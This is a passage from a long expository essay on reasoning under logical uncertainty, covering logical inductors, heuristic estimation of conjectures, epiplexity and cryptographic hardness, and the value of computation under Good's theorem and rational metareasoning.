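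The program must now choose prices that stop the combined trader from making unlimited profits. One way to adjust prices is to raise the price of every share the trader would buy and lower the price of every share it would sell. Because its orders change continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that some set of prices needs no further adjustment. At those prices, the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot make a profit in any world. The program searches for prices close enough to these that the trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n. Its total gain is then less than $1, so no efficient trader exploits the market.

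Traders must be continuous, because a trader who bought the self-referential statement below 80 cents and sold it at 80 cents or more would leave no price at which the market could settle. A continuous trader changes gradually from buying to selling as the price rises, so there is a price at which it does neither.

### What the theorems leave open

This construction is too slow to use in practice. The program finds its prices by trying one set after another, and Garrabrant and colleagues call its running time abysmal. They compare it with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which no computer can run but which has still helped researchers understand learning from data.

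It is also impossible to calculate in general how long the prices take to become accurate. Suppose a program could calculate, for any theorem and any margin, a day after which the price stays within that margin of $1. The price of an unprovable statement converges to something below $1, so for some margin it would be too low after the calculated day. Checking prices after these days while searching for proofs would therefore separate the theorems from all other statements, which no program can do. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can achieve and gives no usable estimate of the computation the reasoner needs for a task.

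A more basic difficulty is that the criterion does not fix any statement's price on any particular day. A logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days, because those changes can alter a trader's total gain by only a finite amount. A program could therefore price the twin prime conjecture at 1 cent for the first billion days and still be a logical inductor. The theorems show why 0.1 is the right long-run price for remote digits of pi, but they do not determine what credence a mathematician should have in a conjecture today.

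The program also does not select which statements to work on. Someone interested in Goldbach's conjecture cannot direct it towards related statements, so it would not have helped Savage's gambler decide whether to calculate a digit. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar idea to choices instead of credences. Its agent considers efficiently computable hypotheses about which option to take and how much reward that option will bring. The agent tests each hypothesis infinitely often and follows those whose predictions of high rewards prove correct.

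Suppose such an agent must repeatedly choose between $2 and a ticket that pays $10 if some remote digit of pi is a 7. According to one hypothesis, the agent should take the ticket and will earn $3 on average. The agent tests this hypothesis, finds that the tickets pay about $1 on average, and so stops relying on it and mostly takes the $2. It never needs a probability for each digit. Oesterheld and colleagues also want their theory to cover games in which other players predict the agent. In these games, assuming that the agent knows every logical truth can lead to contradictions. They prove a result about which strategies several such agents can settle on when they play each other. Like logical induction, the theory describes what happens after endless practice, which an agent facing a single important choice does not get.

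### Estimating before anyone finds a proof

Mathematicians can assign a probability to a statement before it is proved or refuted by working out what would be true if certain quantities were unrelated, then correcting for any relationships they notice. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, call the default assumption the presumption of independence. Under this presumption, someone who knows nothing about how A and B are related estimates the probability of "A and B" by multiplying their separate probabilities.

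The twin prime conjecture is their main example. A random number below N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If the primality of x and of x + 2 were unrelated, both would be prime with probability about 1/ln² N, and there would be about N/ln² N such pairs below N. For N = 1,000,000, this gives about 5,239 pairs.

But x being prime changes the chance that x + 2 is prime. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. If x and x + 2 were independent, both would avoid being multiples of 3 with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, but the real probability is 1/3, so the estimate must be multiplied by 3/4. The corresponding factor is 15/16 for 5 and 35/36 for 7. Multiplying the factors for all primes, including the factor of 2, gives a total correction of about 1.32. The estimate improves further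 if the chance varies with x instead of staying at its value for N, because smaller numbers are more likely to be prime.

| Estimate of twin prime pairs below 1,000,000 | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Independence alone | 5,239 |
| With the correction for divisibility | 6,917 |
| Also letting the chance vary with x | 8,248 |
| Actual number | 8,169 |

The last estimate is off by 79. If the pairs occurred at random, a typical error would be about the square root of 8,248, or 91. The estimate also grows without limit as N increases, so the presumption of independence gives the conjecture a probability of 1.

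That figure cannot be a sensible credence. The same reasoning, before correction, gives a probability of 1 that infinitely many pairs of consecutive numbers are both prime. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Christiano and colleagues distinguish the uncertainty due to chance, which the calculation includes, from the possibility that someone will notice another relationship, which it omits.

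Fermat's last theorem shows how treating numbers as random can mislead. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) cites a 1971 argument for the theorem by Paul Erdős and Stanislaw Ulam, which replaces the perfect powers with random numbers that are equally rare. For fourth powers, the expected number of solutions whose larger term is about N shrinks like 1/N², so the expected total is finite and large solutions are very unlikely. For cubes, it shrinks only like 1/N, so the expected total grows slowly without limit. But Leonhard Euler had shown in the eighteenth century that two positive cubes never add up to a cube. The argument fails for cubes because their equation has algebraic structure that a random set lacks.

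Nobody has yet turned this practice into a precise procedure. Christiano and colleagues want a "heuristic estimator", a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess of its value. They propose six conditions. The guess for a constant should be that constant, the guess for a sum should be the sum of the guesses, and any constraint proved about the quantities should also hold for the guesses. Adding irrelevant arguments should not change a guess, nor should repeating or reordering arguments. When no argument connects two quantities, the guess for their product should be the product of their guesses. The researchers knew of no estimator that met all six conditions.

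Assuming independence can give the wrong probability even for a small logical circuit. One example from Christiano and colleagues has three inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Two intermediate gates each appear to output 1 with probability 3/8, and the final output is 1 if exactly one of them does. Treating the gates as independent gives 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64, or about 0.47. The true probability is 2/8, because the gates share an input and usually give the same output. An estimator can track such correlations, but the best general version they found sometimes produces "probabilities" below 0 or above 1.

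A valid argument can also make an estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each either 1 or −1, and the initial guess for their sum is 0. A proof that A is 1 raises the guess to 1. If B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, so the proof moved the guess away from the truth. Someone who chooses which arguments to present can usually cause this on purpose.

Logical induction and heuristic estimation have complementary weaknesses. Christiano and colleagues point out that a logical inductor would not raise its credence in the twin prime conjecture when first given the argument above. It would rely on such arguments only after many of them had succeeded. A heuristic estimator is meant to take the argument into account immediately, but it has no record of how often overlooked relationships ruin arguments of that kind. A person can combine the two approaches. Someone who finds that nine in ten comparable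 arguments have held up might start with a credence of 0.9 in the next conclusion, though it is often unclear which arguments are comparable.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it could predict that its guesses for some class of quantities were usually too low, it should already have raised them. Researchers have also made practical progress on one narrow problem, estimating the average output of a neural network with random weights. One can run the network on many random inputs or analyse the weights directly. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows that analysing the weights can take less computation when the layers are wide. It is still unknown whether this method can match sampling for very deep or narrow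 random networks, and trained networks are harder because training gives their weights structure.

### Three tests from 2026

Long-standing conjectures are rarely settled in quick succession, so there are few chances to check whether mathematicians' confidence in them was justified. In 2026, several were settled within seven months.

The Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved in November, had the strongest support. It states that all the non-trivial zeros of a certain function lie on one line, and computers had checked more than 12 trillion of them. André Weil and Pierre Deligne had proved versions of it for related functions. There was also an argument from independence, which uses a score for each whole number. The score is 0 if the number is divisible by a square larger than 1. Otherwise, it is +1 if the number has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number.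 The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the total score up to x grows no faster than x^(1/2 + ε) for every positive ε.

About 61 per cent of whole numbers have a non-zero score. If their signs behaved like coin tosses, the hypothesis would hold with probability 1. The total for the first million numbers would then typically be about 780 above or below zero, and the actual total is 212.

The same comparison with coin tosses shows why this argument was stronger evidence than checked cases alone. The Mertens conjecture was that the total always stays between −√x and √x for x above 1. It held for every number anyone had checked, so checked cases supported it as well as the other claim. But a total of coin tosses would eventually leave that range, so the presumption of independence supported only the other claim, which turned out to be true. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved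 the Mertens conjecture in 1985.

Some experts still doubted the Riemann hypothesis. Littlewood thought it was false, and he had proved that the logarithmic integral sometimes underestimates the number of primes, although it overestimates it in every computed case. But several different kinds of evidence agreed, so a credence of 0.95 or more seems reasonable even without hindsight.

Erdős's unit distance conjecture had much weaker support. In 1946 he asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better than a suitable square grid, for which the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's report, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*

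The best proved upper limit, from 1984, was a constant times n^(4/3), far above what the grid achieves. Lowering that limit looked hard, because points on a sphere of a suitable radius reach that rate of growth. The main evidence for the conjecture was that nobody had found a better arrangement.

Independence was a poor guide here because the question concerns the best arrangement, not a typical one. Seven points have 14 coordinates, three of which only fix the figure's position and rotation. If every unit distance used up one of the remaining 11 degrees of freedom, seven points could have at most 11 unit distances. A regular hexagon with a point at its centre has 12. Since special structure beats the simple count even with seven points, it was always possible that some unknown structure would beat the grid.

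How strongly an unsuccessful search counts as evidence depends on how likely it was to succeed if there was something to find. Suppose an observer in 1946 gave even odds that a better arrangement existed, and thought that each decade of work had a 10 per cent chance of finding it if it did. After eight unsuccessful decades, the observer's credence in Erdős's conjecture would be 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9⁸), or about 0.70. With a 50 per cent chance per decade, it would be above 0.99. The higher figure requires a lot of confidence in the search, and mathematicians had no good way to measure how thorough they had been.

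The third test comes from computer science. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points. Standard methods take time roughly proportional to n² for the first problem and n³ for the second. Two hypotheses held that no algorithm could lower these exponents, and researchers relied on them to argue that many other problems are hard.

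In October 2026 Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted both in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, reducing the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Vassilevska Williams explained in a note that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which she and Alman then simplified and strengthened.

Decades of failed attempts to find faster methods had supported these hypotheses, and so had the links between problems. A much faster method for any one of a large family of problems would have given a faster method for shortest paths, so researchers working on all of them had in effect searched for the same thing. But in 2018 Daniel Kane, Shachar Lovett and Shay Moran gave a reason for caution by showing that about n log² n simple comparisons are enough to solve 3SUM, if the computation needed to choose them is not counted. So the number of comparisons needed could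 not be why the problem took n² steps.

The failed attempts were good evidence against a large improvement but very poor evidence against a tiny one. If constant factors are ignored, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves less than 2 per cent of the work on a list of a billion numbers. The list would need about 10^376 numbers for the same change to halve the work. A careful observer could have been almost certain that no practical algorithm would come close to an exponent of 1.5, and still have assigned a probability of only 0.6 or 0.7 to the exponent being exactly 2.

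Suppose someone had a credence of 0.9 in each of the Riemann hypothesis, Erdős's conjecture and the pair of computing hypotheses, counted as one claim because a single paper refuted both. If the three were independent, the chance that at least two would fail was about 3 per cent. That suggests overconfidence, but three cases can't establish it, and lower credences are easy to recommend once the answers are known. The conjectures settled first may also be atypical. Finding one counterexample or algorithm refutes a claim that none exists, while a proof has to rule out every possible one, so false conjectures of this kind may be settled sooner than true ones.

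## How much can a reasoner with limited time learn from data it already has?

Encryption can protect a message by leaving an eavesdropper short of data or computing time. Suppose a sender has a text of a million bits and shares a pad of a million random bits with the recipient. The sender encrypts the text by flipping each bit where the pad has a 1. Any text of the same length could have produced the resulting file, and every pad was equally likely. An eavesdropper therefore learns only the text's length from the file, even with unlimited computation. This method is called a one-time pad, and the uncertainty it creates is empirical because the eavesdropper lacks the pad.

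Sharing a million random bits is awkward, so the two parties may instead share a random 128-bit key and use a publicly known program to stretch it into a pad. The eavesdropper can now, in principle, try all of the roughly 3.4 × 10^38 keys. Almost certainly only the right one will turn the file into readable English, so the file and the program together determine the text. But a computer testing a billion billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. If there is no faster method, the eavesdropper lacks only computation but is no better off in practice than with the one-time pad.

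### Shannon entropy

Claude Shannon's theory of information, published in 1948, measures uncertainty without regard to computing time. An outcome with probability p has a surprisal of log₂(1/p) bits, and the entropy of an uncertain quantity is its average surprisal. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads three quarters of the time has about 0.81, and a random 128-bit key has 128. No code can record the outcomes in fewer bits, on average, than their entropy. The 87,653rd digit of pi has an entropy of zero, because pi is a constant in any probability space.

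Deterministic processing cannot increase Shannon entropy. A fixed procedure may turn two inputs into the same output, which merges their probabilities, but it cannot turn one input into two different outputs. A program that stretches a 128-bit key into a longer file can produce at most 2^128 different files, so the entropy of its output is at most 128 bits, however long the file is.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses several cases that seem to conflict with this rule. Deterministic generators produce numbers that can be treated as random in almost every application. Mathematicians derive new knowledge from axioms without any outside information. The game program AlphaZero learned to play chess at a superhuman level by playing against itself, with no human games. The rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes and the training algorithm is also short, but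 the resulting network has tens of millions of parameters.

A player with unlimited time would not need those parameters, because a short program that searches every line of play would find the best moves. The classical rule is therefore correct for a reasoner that has already worked out every consequence of what it knows. Finzi and colleagues propose a different measure for reasoners with limited time.

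### Structure and noise

Their definition starts with programs that assign probabilities to files of n bits. Each program must be able to calculate the probability of any given file, and to generate random files with those probabilities, within a time limit T(n). For a random file X, the best program P is the one that minimises

|P| + average of log₂(1/P(X)),

where |P| is the length of the program in bits. The length of this best program is the "epiplexity" of the data, short for epistemic complexity. The average surprisal that remains is the time-bounded entropy.

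If the coin that lands heads three quarters of the time is tossed a million times, a program that treats it as fair has a total surprisal of 1,000,000 bits. Including the bias might add 20 bits to the program, but it reduces the surprisal to about 811,000 bits, so the best program includes it. A refinement that added 500 bits to the program and reduced the surprisal by only 300 would not be worth including.

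Pure noise has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, since a very short program can give every file the same probability. A file that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either. Data have high epiplexity when only a long program can capture their regularities, but it is hard to prove that particular data meet this condition. Finzi and colleagues show that, if certain functions are hard to reverse, epiplexity can grow at least in proportion to log n, where n is the length of the data in bits. For a million bits, log₂ n is only about 20. They acknowledge that this bound is far below what their measurements suggest for natural data.

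### A million bits from a 128-bit seed

A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic program that stretches a short random seed into a long output that no fast test can reliably tell from random bits. Let ε be the largest difference between any fast test's pass rates on the generator's outputs and on truly random files. Finzi and colleagues prove that for n-bit outputs, the time-bounded entropy lies between n − 2 − nε and n + c, where c is a small constant. The epiplexity is at most c + nε.

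Suppose n is a million and a fast model assigns the generator's outputs lower surprisal than random noise. Anyone could use the model to test whether a file's surprisal is at least t bits below a million. The model's probabilities add up to 1, so at most 2^(1,000,000 − t) files can pass, and a random file passes with probability at most 2^(−t). If the generator is secure, its outputs pass with probability at most 2^(−t) + ε.

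Adding these limits for every t from 1 to a million gives at most 1 + 1,000,000ε, and allowing for fractions of a bit adds at most 1 more. If ε is 2^(−40), then 1,000,000ε is about a millionth of a bit, so the model can save at most about 2 bits on average. The time-bounded entropy is therefore at least about 999,998 bits, while the Shannon entropy is 128 bits if different seeds always produce different files.

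Strictly, the theorem describes what happens as seeds get longer, and "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the seed's length. For a seed of exactly 128 bits, we must specify a computing budget and a value of ε for that budget. The same argument then applies, because each test runs the model only once.

The table shows how uncertain different readers are about the part of such a file they have not seen. All the readers know how the generator works.

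| Reader | Before seeing any of the file | After seeing the first 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Has the seed | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| No seed, unlimited time | 128 bits | Almost 0 bits |
| No seed, limited time | Almost 1,000,000 bits | Almost 999,000 bits |

The first 1,000 bits almost certainly match only one seed, so a reader with unlimited time can find that seed and calculate the remaining bits. For a reader with limited time, every bit is still something like a coin toss. By the unlimited-computation test, 128 bits of this reader's initial doubt are empirical, and nearly all the rest is logical. Once the reader has seen the first 1,000 bits, practically all the remaining doubt is logical.

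Knowing how a file was produced matters in the same way. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) considers a learner who has to discover the patterns in prices from simulated market crises. If the learner is given the simulator's source code, the epiplexity of the same prices can fall sharply.

### Functions that are hard to reverse

Secure generators exist only if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to calculate but hard to reverse, meaning that any fast program given an output has a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate because multiplication is quick and there is no publicly known fast way to recover the primes on an ordinary computer.

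With one-way functions, the order in which a reasoner learns data matters. In Shannon's theory, the total entropy of two quantities is the same whichever one the reasoner learns first. Suppose X is a random input and Y is the output of a one-way function that gives every input a different output. A reasoner who learns X first can calculate Y, but one who learns Y first may be unable to find X in the time available, even though Y determines it.

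If no fast program can find X from Y with probability above 2^(−100), a fast reader who has seen Y still has at least 100 bits of uncertainty about X. Otherwise, the reader could guess X by sampling from their own credences and would be right with probability above 2^(−100). Finzi and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

They also prove that a fast model that predicts such a function well in the forward direction must violate Bayes' theorem, which requires a pair to have the same probability whether the model starts with X and then predicts Y, or starts with Y and then predicts X. In the example above, the two probabilities must differ by a factor of about 2^100 for at least one pair. The earlier proof that no program can be coherent concerned infinitely many sentences of arithmetic. Here, each question has a finite answer that a slow program could find, so the time limit alone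 causes the incoherence.

Time-bounded entropy limits how long a model may run, but not how long it takes the reader to find that model. For one particular file, a very good model would be the generator with the right seed written into it. That model is short and fast and leaves no surprisal, but the reader has no practical way to find it. The theorem about generators avoids this difficulty by averaging over all the seeds.

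*The program is still there* (2026) shows that if one-way functions exist, there are files of N bits that a fast program of only about √N bits can print, yet no fast algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding even a program of N/2 bits that prints them. For N = 1,000,000, a program of about 1,000 bits would exist, but a fast algorithm would almost certainly fail to find one of 500,000 bits, although the theorem strictly applies only to sufficiently large N. The obstacle would disappear if P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, because a fast algorithm could then build the shortest fast program for the file one bit at a time.

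### What neural networks learned

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. In their simpler method, they record a network's average surprisal, or loss, throughout training and measure the area between the loss curve and its final value. The area is small for noise, where the loss never falls, and for simple patterns, where it falls almost at once. The area is large when the network keeps improving for a long time.

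They tried this approach on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. The networks received a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later.

| Rule | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity | Loss during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Low | Low | Quickly reached its minimum |
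| 30 | Maximal | Almost none | Did not improve |
| 54 | Medium | High | Kept falling slowly |

Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so after 48 steps the row is a shifted copy of the original. Rule 30 is almost as easy to write down, but the networks could not distinguish its results from noise. Rule 54 produces moving patterns that collide in regular ways, and the networks could learn some of these regularities.

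These results describe the networks better than the formal definition. A short program can apply rule 30 for 48 steps with 48 table look-ups per cell, which is much less work than running even the smallest network. If the definition's time limit allows those look-ups, both the epiplexity and the time-bounded entropy should be low. Finzi and colleagues recognise that using one kind of network instead of all programs can cause errors, and they expect the effect on their comparisons to be minor, but for rule 30 the effect is large.

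Another experiment shows the same problem with rule 54. Some networks predicted the row after 64 steps directly, while others also wrote out intermediate rows. With enough computation, writing out the intermediate rows suddenly gave a shorter total description, and the measured epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because those networks had learned to apply the rule step by step.

A further test combined missing data with missing computation. The networks had to predict four steps of rule 30 on 32 cells, with up to five of the starting cells hidden. With h cells hidden, the loss eventually fell to h bits, the uncertainty that the missing cells make unavoidable. But the computation needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with h, as it would if the networks were testing all 2^h possibilities. The measured epiplexity also rose, because the networks had to learn how to infer the hidden cells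 as well as how to apply the rule.

To test the effect of order, Finzi and colleagues trained networks of 1 million to 160 million parameters on records of chess games. In one version of the data, the moves came before the final position, and in the other they came after it. Working out the position from the moves is straightforward, but working out the moves from the position is harder. The position-first version had higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity, though the difference vanished when the networks had little computing power.

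The researchers then gave 10-million-parameter networks 50,000 examples of each of two new tasks. The two versions did equally well on chess puzzles, but the position-first networks were considerably better at judging which side was ahead. They seem to have learned more about chess positions because they had more trouble predicting the games, though two tasks are not much evidence for a general rule.

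How far to trust the numbers also depends on how they were measured. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, call the area under the loss curve a non-rigorous estimate because it does not provide a code from which anyone could rebuild the trained network. Their alternative provides such a code. A "student" network proposes its own training examples, a "teacher" network selects among them, and the code records only the selections, which take very few bits when the two networks nearly agree. The area method usually gives figures several times larger, but the two methods tend to rank similar datasets in the same order.

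Later work supports using epiplexity for broad comparisons. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) measured it for programs that generate artificial training data, then tested how well networks trained on those data learned to predict ordinary text. Programs with higher epiplexity tended to produce better predictors. The rank correlation with prediction error was −0.64 for epiplexity, but only −0.08 for the leftover entropy. Epiplexity was worse at ranking programs from a single search. In two of three searches, an earlier program had more epiplexity than the final one, even though the final programs led to better predictions.

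*Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses epiplexity to choose and create training data, and reports better results than existing methods. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) examines a mathematical approximation to epiplexity and gives a counterexample in which the property that the approximation rewards does not make what a network learns more useful.

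### Cryptography as a bet

The theorem about the million-bit file assumes the generator is secure, and nobody has proved that any generator is. A proof would show that one-way functions exist, and therefore that P and NP are different, which is one of the main open questions in mathematics. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) describes a result by Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass that one-way functions exist exactly when every fast program makes mistakes on a non-negligible share of files when calculating the length of the shortest program that prints each file within a time limit.

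A reader of the million-bit file is therefore logically uncertain about both what the unseen bits are and whether there is a quick way to work them out. People who use encryption have to act before anyone settles the second question, so they rely on an unproved mathematical claim. Their main evidence is that experts have tried to break the system and failed. Researchers trusted the 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses on the same kind of evidence until October 2026. A month earlier, Pimpale (2026) had warned in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that AI might overturn the "shaky math assumptions" behind public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key.

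On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but said that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They saw no immediate threat to the public. They said the findings do not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers, which use different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

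The encrypted files and the programs that produced them were the same before and after the discovery. Anyone who had been confident in the affected mathematics was wrong about something they could have worked out with enough reasoning. Yet most people learned of the weaknesses from an announcement, without doing any mathematics. A website operator who wants to know whether their system is affected could try to repeat the discovery or wait for someone to name the algorithms. The operator's uncertainty is logical because computation could resolve it, but an observation, such as reading the names, could also resolve it.

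The announcement also shows why a lack of published attacks is limited evidence of security. The companies told the US government first, so for a time the public saw no sign of weaknesses that others already knew about. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.9 that a system is secure, and thinks that if it isn't, researchers have an 80 per cent chance of finding an attack within ten years. If researchers would always publish what they found, ten years without a published attack would raise the credence to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2), or about 0.98. If they would keep half of such attacks secret, it would rise only to about 0.94.

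The cryptographer Goldwasser argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that confidence in a system should come from its ability to withstand rigorous scrutiny, not from the absence of attacks.

Users can also reduce the risk by combining two systems so that an attacker has to break both. If each system had a 5 per cent chance of failing and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 0.25 per cent. But the failures may not be independent, even when the systems rely on different mathematics, because a practical algorithm showing that P = NP would break both.

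An eavesdropper can store an encrypted message today and wait for a better method of attack. If one appears, the stored message may become readable without any more data from the sender. Someone choosing an encryption system for medical records that must stay private for 50 years is therefore betting that mathematicians, with the help of computers, don't already know how to break it and won't find a way in that time.

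## When is it better to think longer, and when to gather more data?

Anyone choosing an encryption system must eventually stop studying the options and pick one. Decision theory has a well-established account of how much an observation is worth to someone making a decision, and Hacking extended it to calculations.

### Free information and free thinking

Suppose a person will pick one of several options and can first learn the answer to some question at no cost. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that the expected value of choosing after learning the answer is never lower than the expected value of choosing now. It is higher if some answer the person thinks possible would lead them to a better option. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of the theorem in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson.

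The theorem compares an average with a single figure:

Sum over answers of P(answer) × (value of the best option given that answer) ≥ value of the best option now.

Learning the answer before choosing can't lower the expected value of the choice, because a person can always ignore the answer and make the same choice they would make now. Picking the best option for each possible answer does at least as well.

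This assumes that the person updates by conditioning, then takes the best option, and that learning the answer doesn't change what the options are worth. The last assumption can fail. For example, two neighbours can agree to share the cost of a flood, but not once they both know whose house will flood. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* argues that the general conclusion is false. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow also think it may be false. They instead advise making your act depend on the answer to a question, and think looking first is rational only when it is a way of doing that.

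Hacking used Good's theorem to answer Savage, whose gambler had to bet on a remote digit of pi. In Hacking's example, a person has to say whether two quantities are equal and, if not, which is larger. The person could calculate the answer but hasn't.

| Answer | Credence | Prize if correct | Value of guessing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.2 | $4 | $0.80 |
| First is larger | 0.4 | $2 | $0.80 |
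| Second is larger | 0.4 | $2 | $0.80 |

Suppose a calculation has three possible answers, and you win a prize for naming the right one. One answer has a probability of 0.2 and pays $4, and the other two each have a probability of 0.4 and pay $2. Any guess is worth 80 cents on average. Someone who completes the calculation will always win the prize, so they can expect 0.2 × $4 + 0.4 × $2 + 0.4 × $2 = $2.40. That is $1.60 more than guessing, before the cost of the steps. If each step costs 25 cents, the calculation is worth doing if it takes six steps ($1.50) but not if it takes seven ($1.75).

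A partial calculation can also be worth buying. Suppose a shorter method shows only whether the quantities are equal. With probability 0.2 they are, and the person wins $4. Otherwise the person has an even chance of guessing the larger quantity, which is worth $1 on average. The expected winnings are $1.60, 80 cents more than from guessing blind, so the method is worth buying if it takes three steps but not if it takes four.

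The same calculation would apply if the two quantities were the contents of two sealed bags and someone charged 25 cents for each stage of counting them. Under the standard theory, only the counting could be worth paying for.

Calculations can go wrong, though, so it matters how much a person trusts them. Suppose an engineer is 99 per cent sure that a new formula is correct. Using it earns $100 if it is correct and nothing otherwise, while an older formula earns $50 for certain. A free check of the new formula gives the wrong verdict 5 per cent of the time. Without the check, the engineer would use the new formula and could expect $99. An engineer who treats the verdict as proof can expect only $97, because the check rejects a correct formula about five times as often as it catches a faulty one. An engineer who conditions on the verdict avoids this loss, because they would still be 84 per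 cent sure of the formula after a failed check and would use it anyway. Good's theorem applies only to an engineer who conditions on the verdict.

### Who should have thought harder

Pettigrew uses Good's theorem to argue that people ought to reason when the expected gain outweighs the time and effort it takes, and that others can fairly criticise them if they don't. Someone who has taught logic for years can derive a simple logical law in moments, so it would be irrational for them to doubt it. A student who has just learned to draw up truth tables would have to work much harder, and may reasonably stay unsure for longer.

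This test depends on how much time or money the reasoning would take and how much it would be worth to a particular person, so it doesn't need the measure of complexity that Eells lacked. Pettigrew also gives a version of the theorem for accuracy, in which free information never makes a person expect their credences to become less accurate. This version covers people who have no bet or decision to make, but it doesn't determine how much time or money they should spend, because that depends on how they weigh accuracy against each.

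The obligation to reason is often weak. A person may have credences in some statements but none in their combinations. Pettigrew holds that they must reason only if the gain exceeds the cost on every way of filling in the missing credences. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 in A and 0.5 in B, and can choose between $1 and a ticket that pays $4 if both are true. The probability that both are true could then be anything from 0 to 0.5. If it is 0.25, working out whether both are true is worth 75 cents. If it is 0, the ticket is certainly worthless and the calculation gains them nothing. Under Pettigrew's rule, they are therefore never obliged to pay for the calculation, however cheap it is.

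Pettigrew also offers an explanation of why an ideal reasoner should know all of logic but not every fact about the world. A reasoner with no limits on computation gives up nothing by thinking, so by Good's theorem it should work out all of logic. Observations still use up its resources, so it may reasonably go without some of them. On this account, the difference between logic and observation comes from the resources each one takes. A reasoner with perfect sensors that took no resources to use would also be obliged to find out everything those sensors could reach.

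### Thinking about whether to think

The person in Hacking's example knew how many steps the calculation would take. People usually have to estimate this, and estimating takes thought. Suppose the same calculation, at 25 cents a step, were equally likely to take four steps or ten. Doing it regardless would cost $1.75 on average, more than the $1.60 it is worth. Someone who knew its length beforehand would do it only if it took four steps, gaining 60 cents in that case, or 30 cents on average. It would therefore be worth spending one step to find out the length, but not two. However, the person may not know how many steps finding the length will take either, and could spend another step estimating that, and so on without end.

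Gathering data raises the same difficulty. The standard theory hides it by assuming that a reasoner can work out the expected value of an observation instantly and without using any resources, so that only the observation itself uses them. This assumption makes no sense for thinking, because anyone who could do all that reasoning without using resources could do the calculation that way too. A bounded reasoner has to use computation to decide whether to observe or think, though it can sometimes decide whether to think without making an observation first.

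Hacking's axioms at least prevent this regress from becoming a contradiction. They apply only to what a person knows, and someone who has not worked out the value of a calculation doesn't know it. That person may start calculating based on a rough estimate, or guess the answer immediately, without violating an axiom. This avoids the paradox Savage feared, but it doesn't determine when to stop calculating.

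Computer scientists needed such advice for programs that plan or play games, which have to choose which possibilities to examine before they act. In 1991 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out a theory called rational metareasoning, in which a program chooses its computations by what they are expected to add to its decision. The value of a computation c is

VOC(c) = sum over results r of P(r) × V(r) − V(now) − cost(c),

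where V(now) is the expected value of the action that currently looks best and V(r) is the expected value of the action that would look best after result r. This is the gain from Good's theorem minus the cost of thinking. For Hacking's six-step calculation, it is $2.40 − $0.80 − $1.50 = $0.10. If no computation has a positive value, *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) explains, the program should stop thinking and act. The paper brings the theory to language models, on the grounds that different problems call for different amounts of thought. A driver has to react quickly to a sudden obstacle, while someone choosing a retirement investment should deliberate.

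The formula values each computation as if the program had to act immediately afterwards. Russell and Wefald made this simplifying assumption to keep the theory usable, but it can make a program stop too soon. Suppose a program can take $2 or a ticket that pays $3 if the sum of two remote digits of pi is even. Before the program computes either digit, the ticket's expected value is $1.50. Computing one digit costs 10 cents and leaves the chance of an even sum at one half, whatever the digit is. The formula therefore values this computation at minus 10 cents, and the program takes the $2. But computing both digits would reveal whether the ticket wins, so the program could choose the better option. Its expected payoff would be $2.50, or $2.30 after paying for both digits, which is 30 cents more than it gets by taking the $2 immediately.

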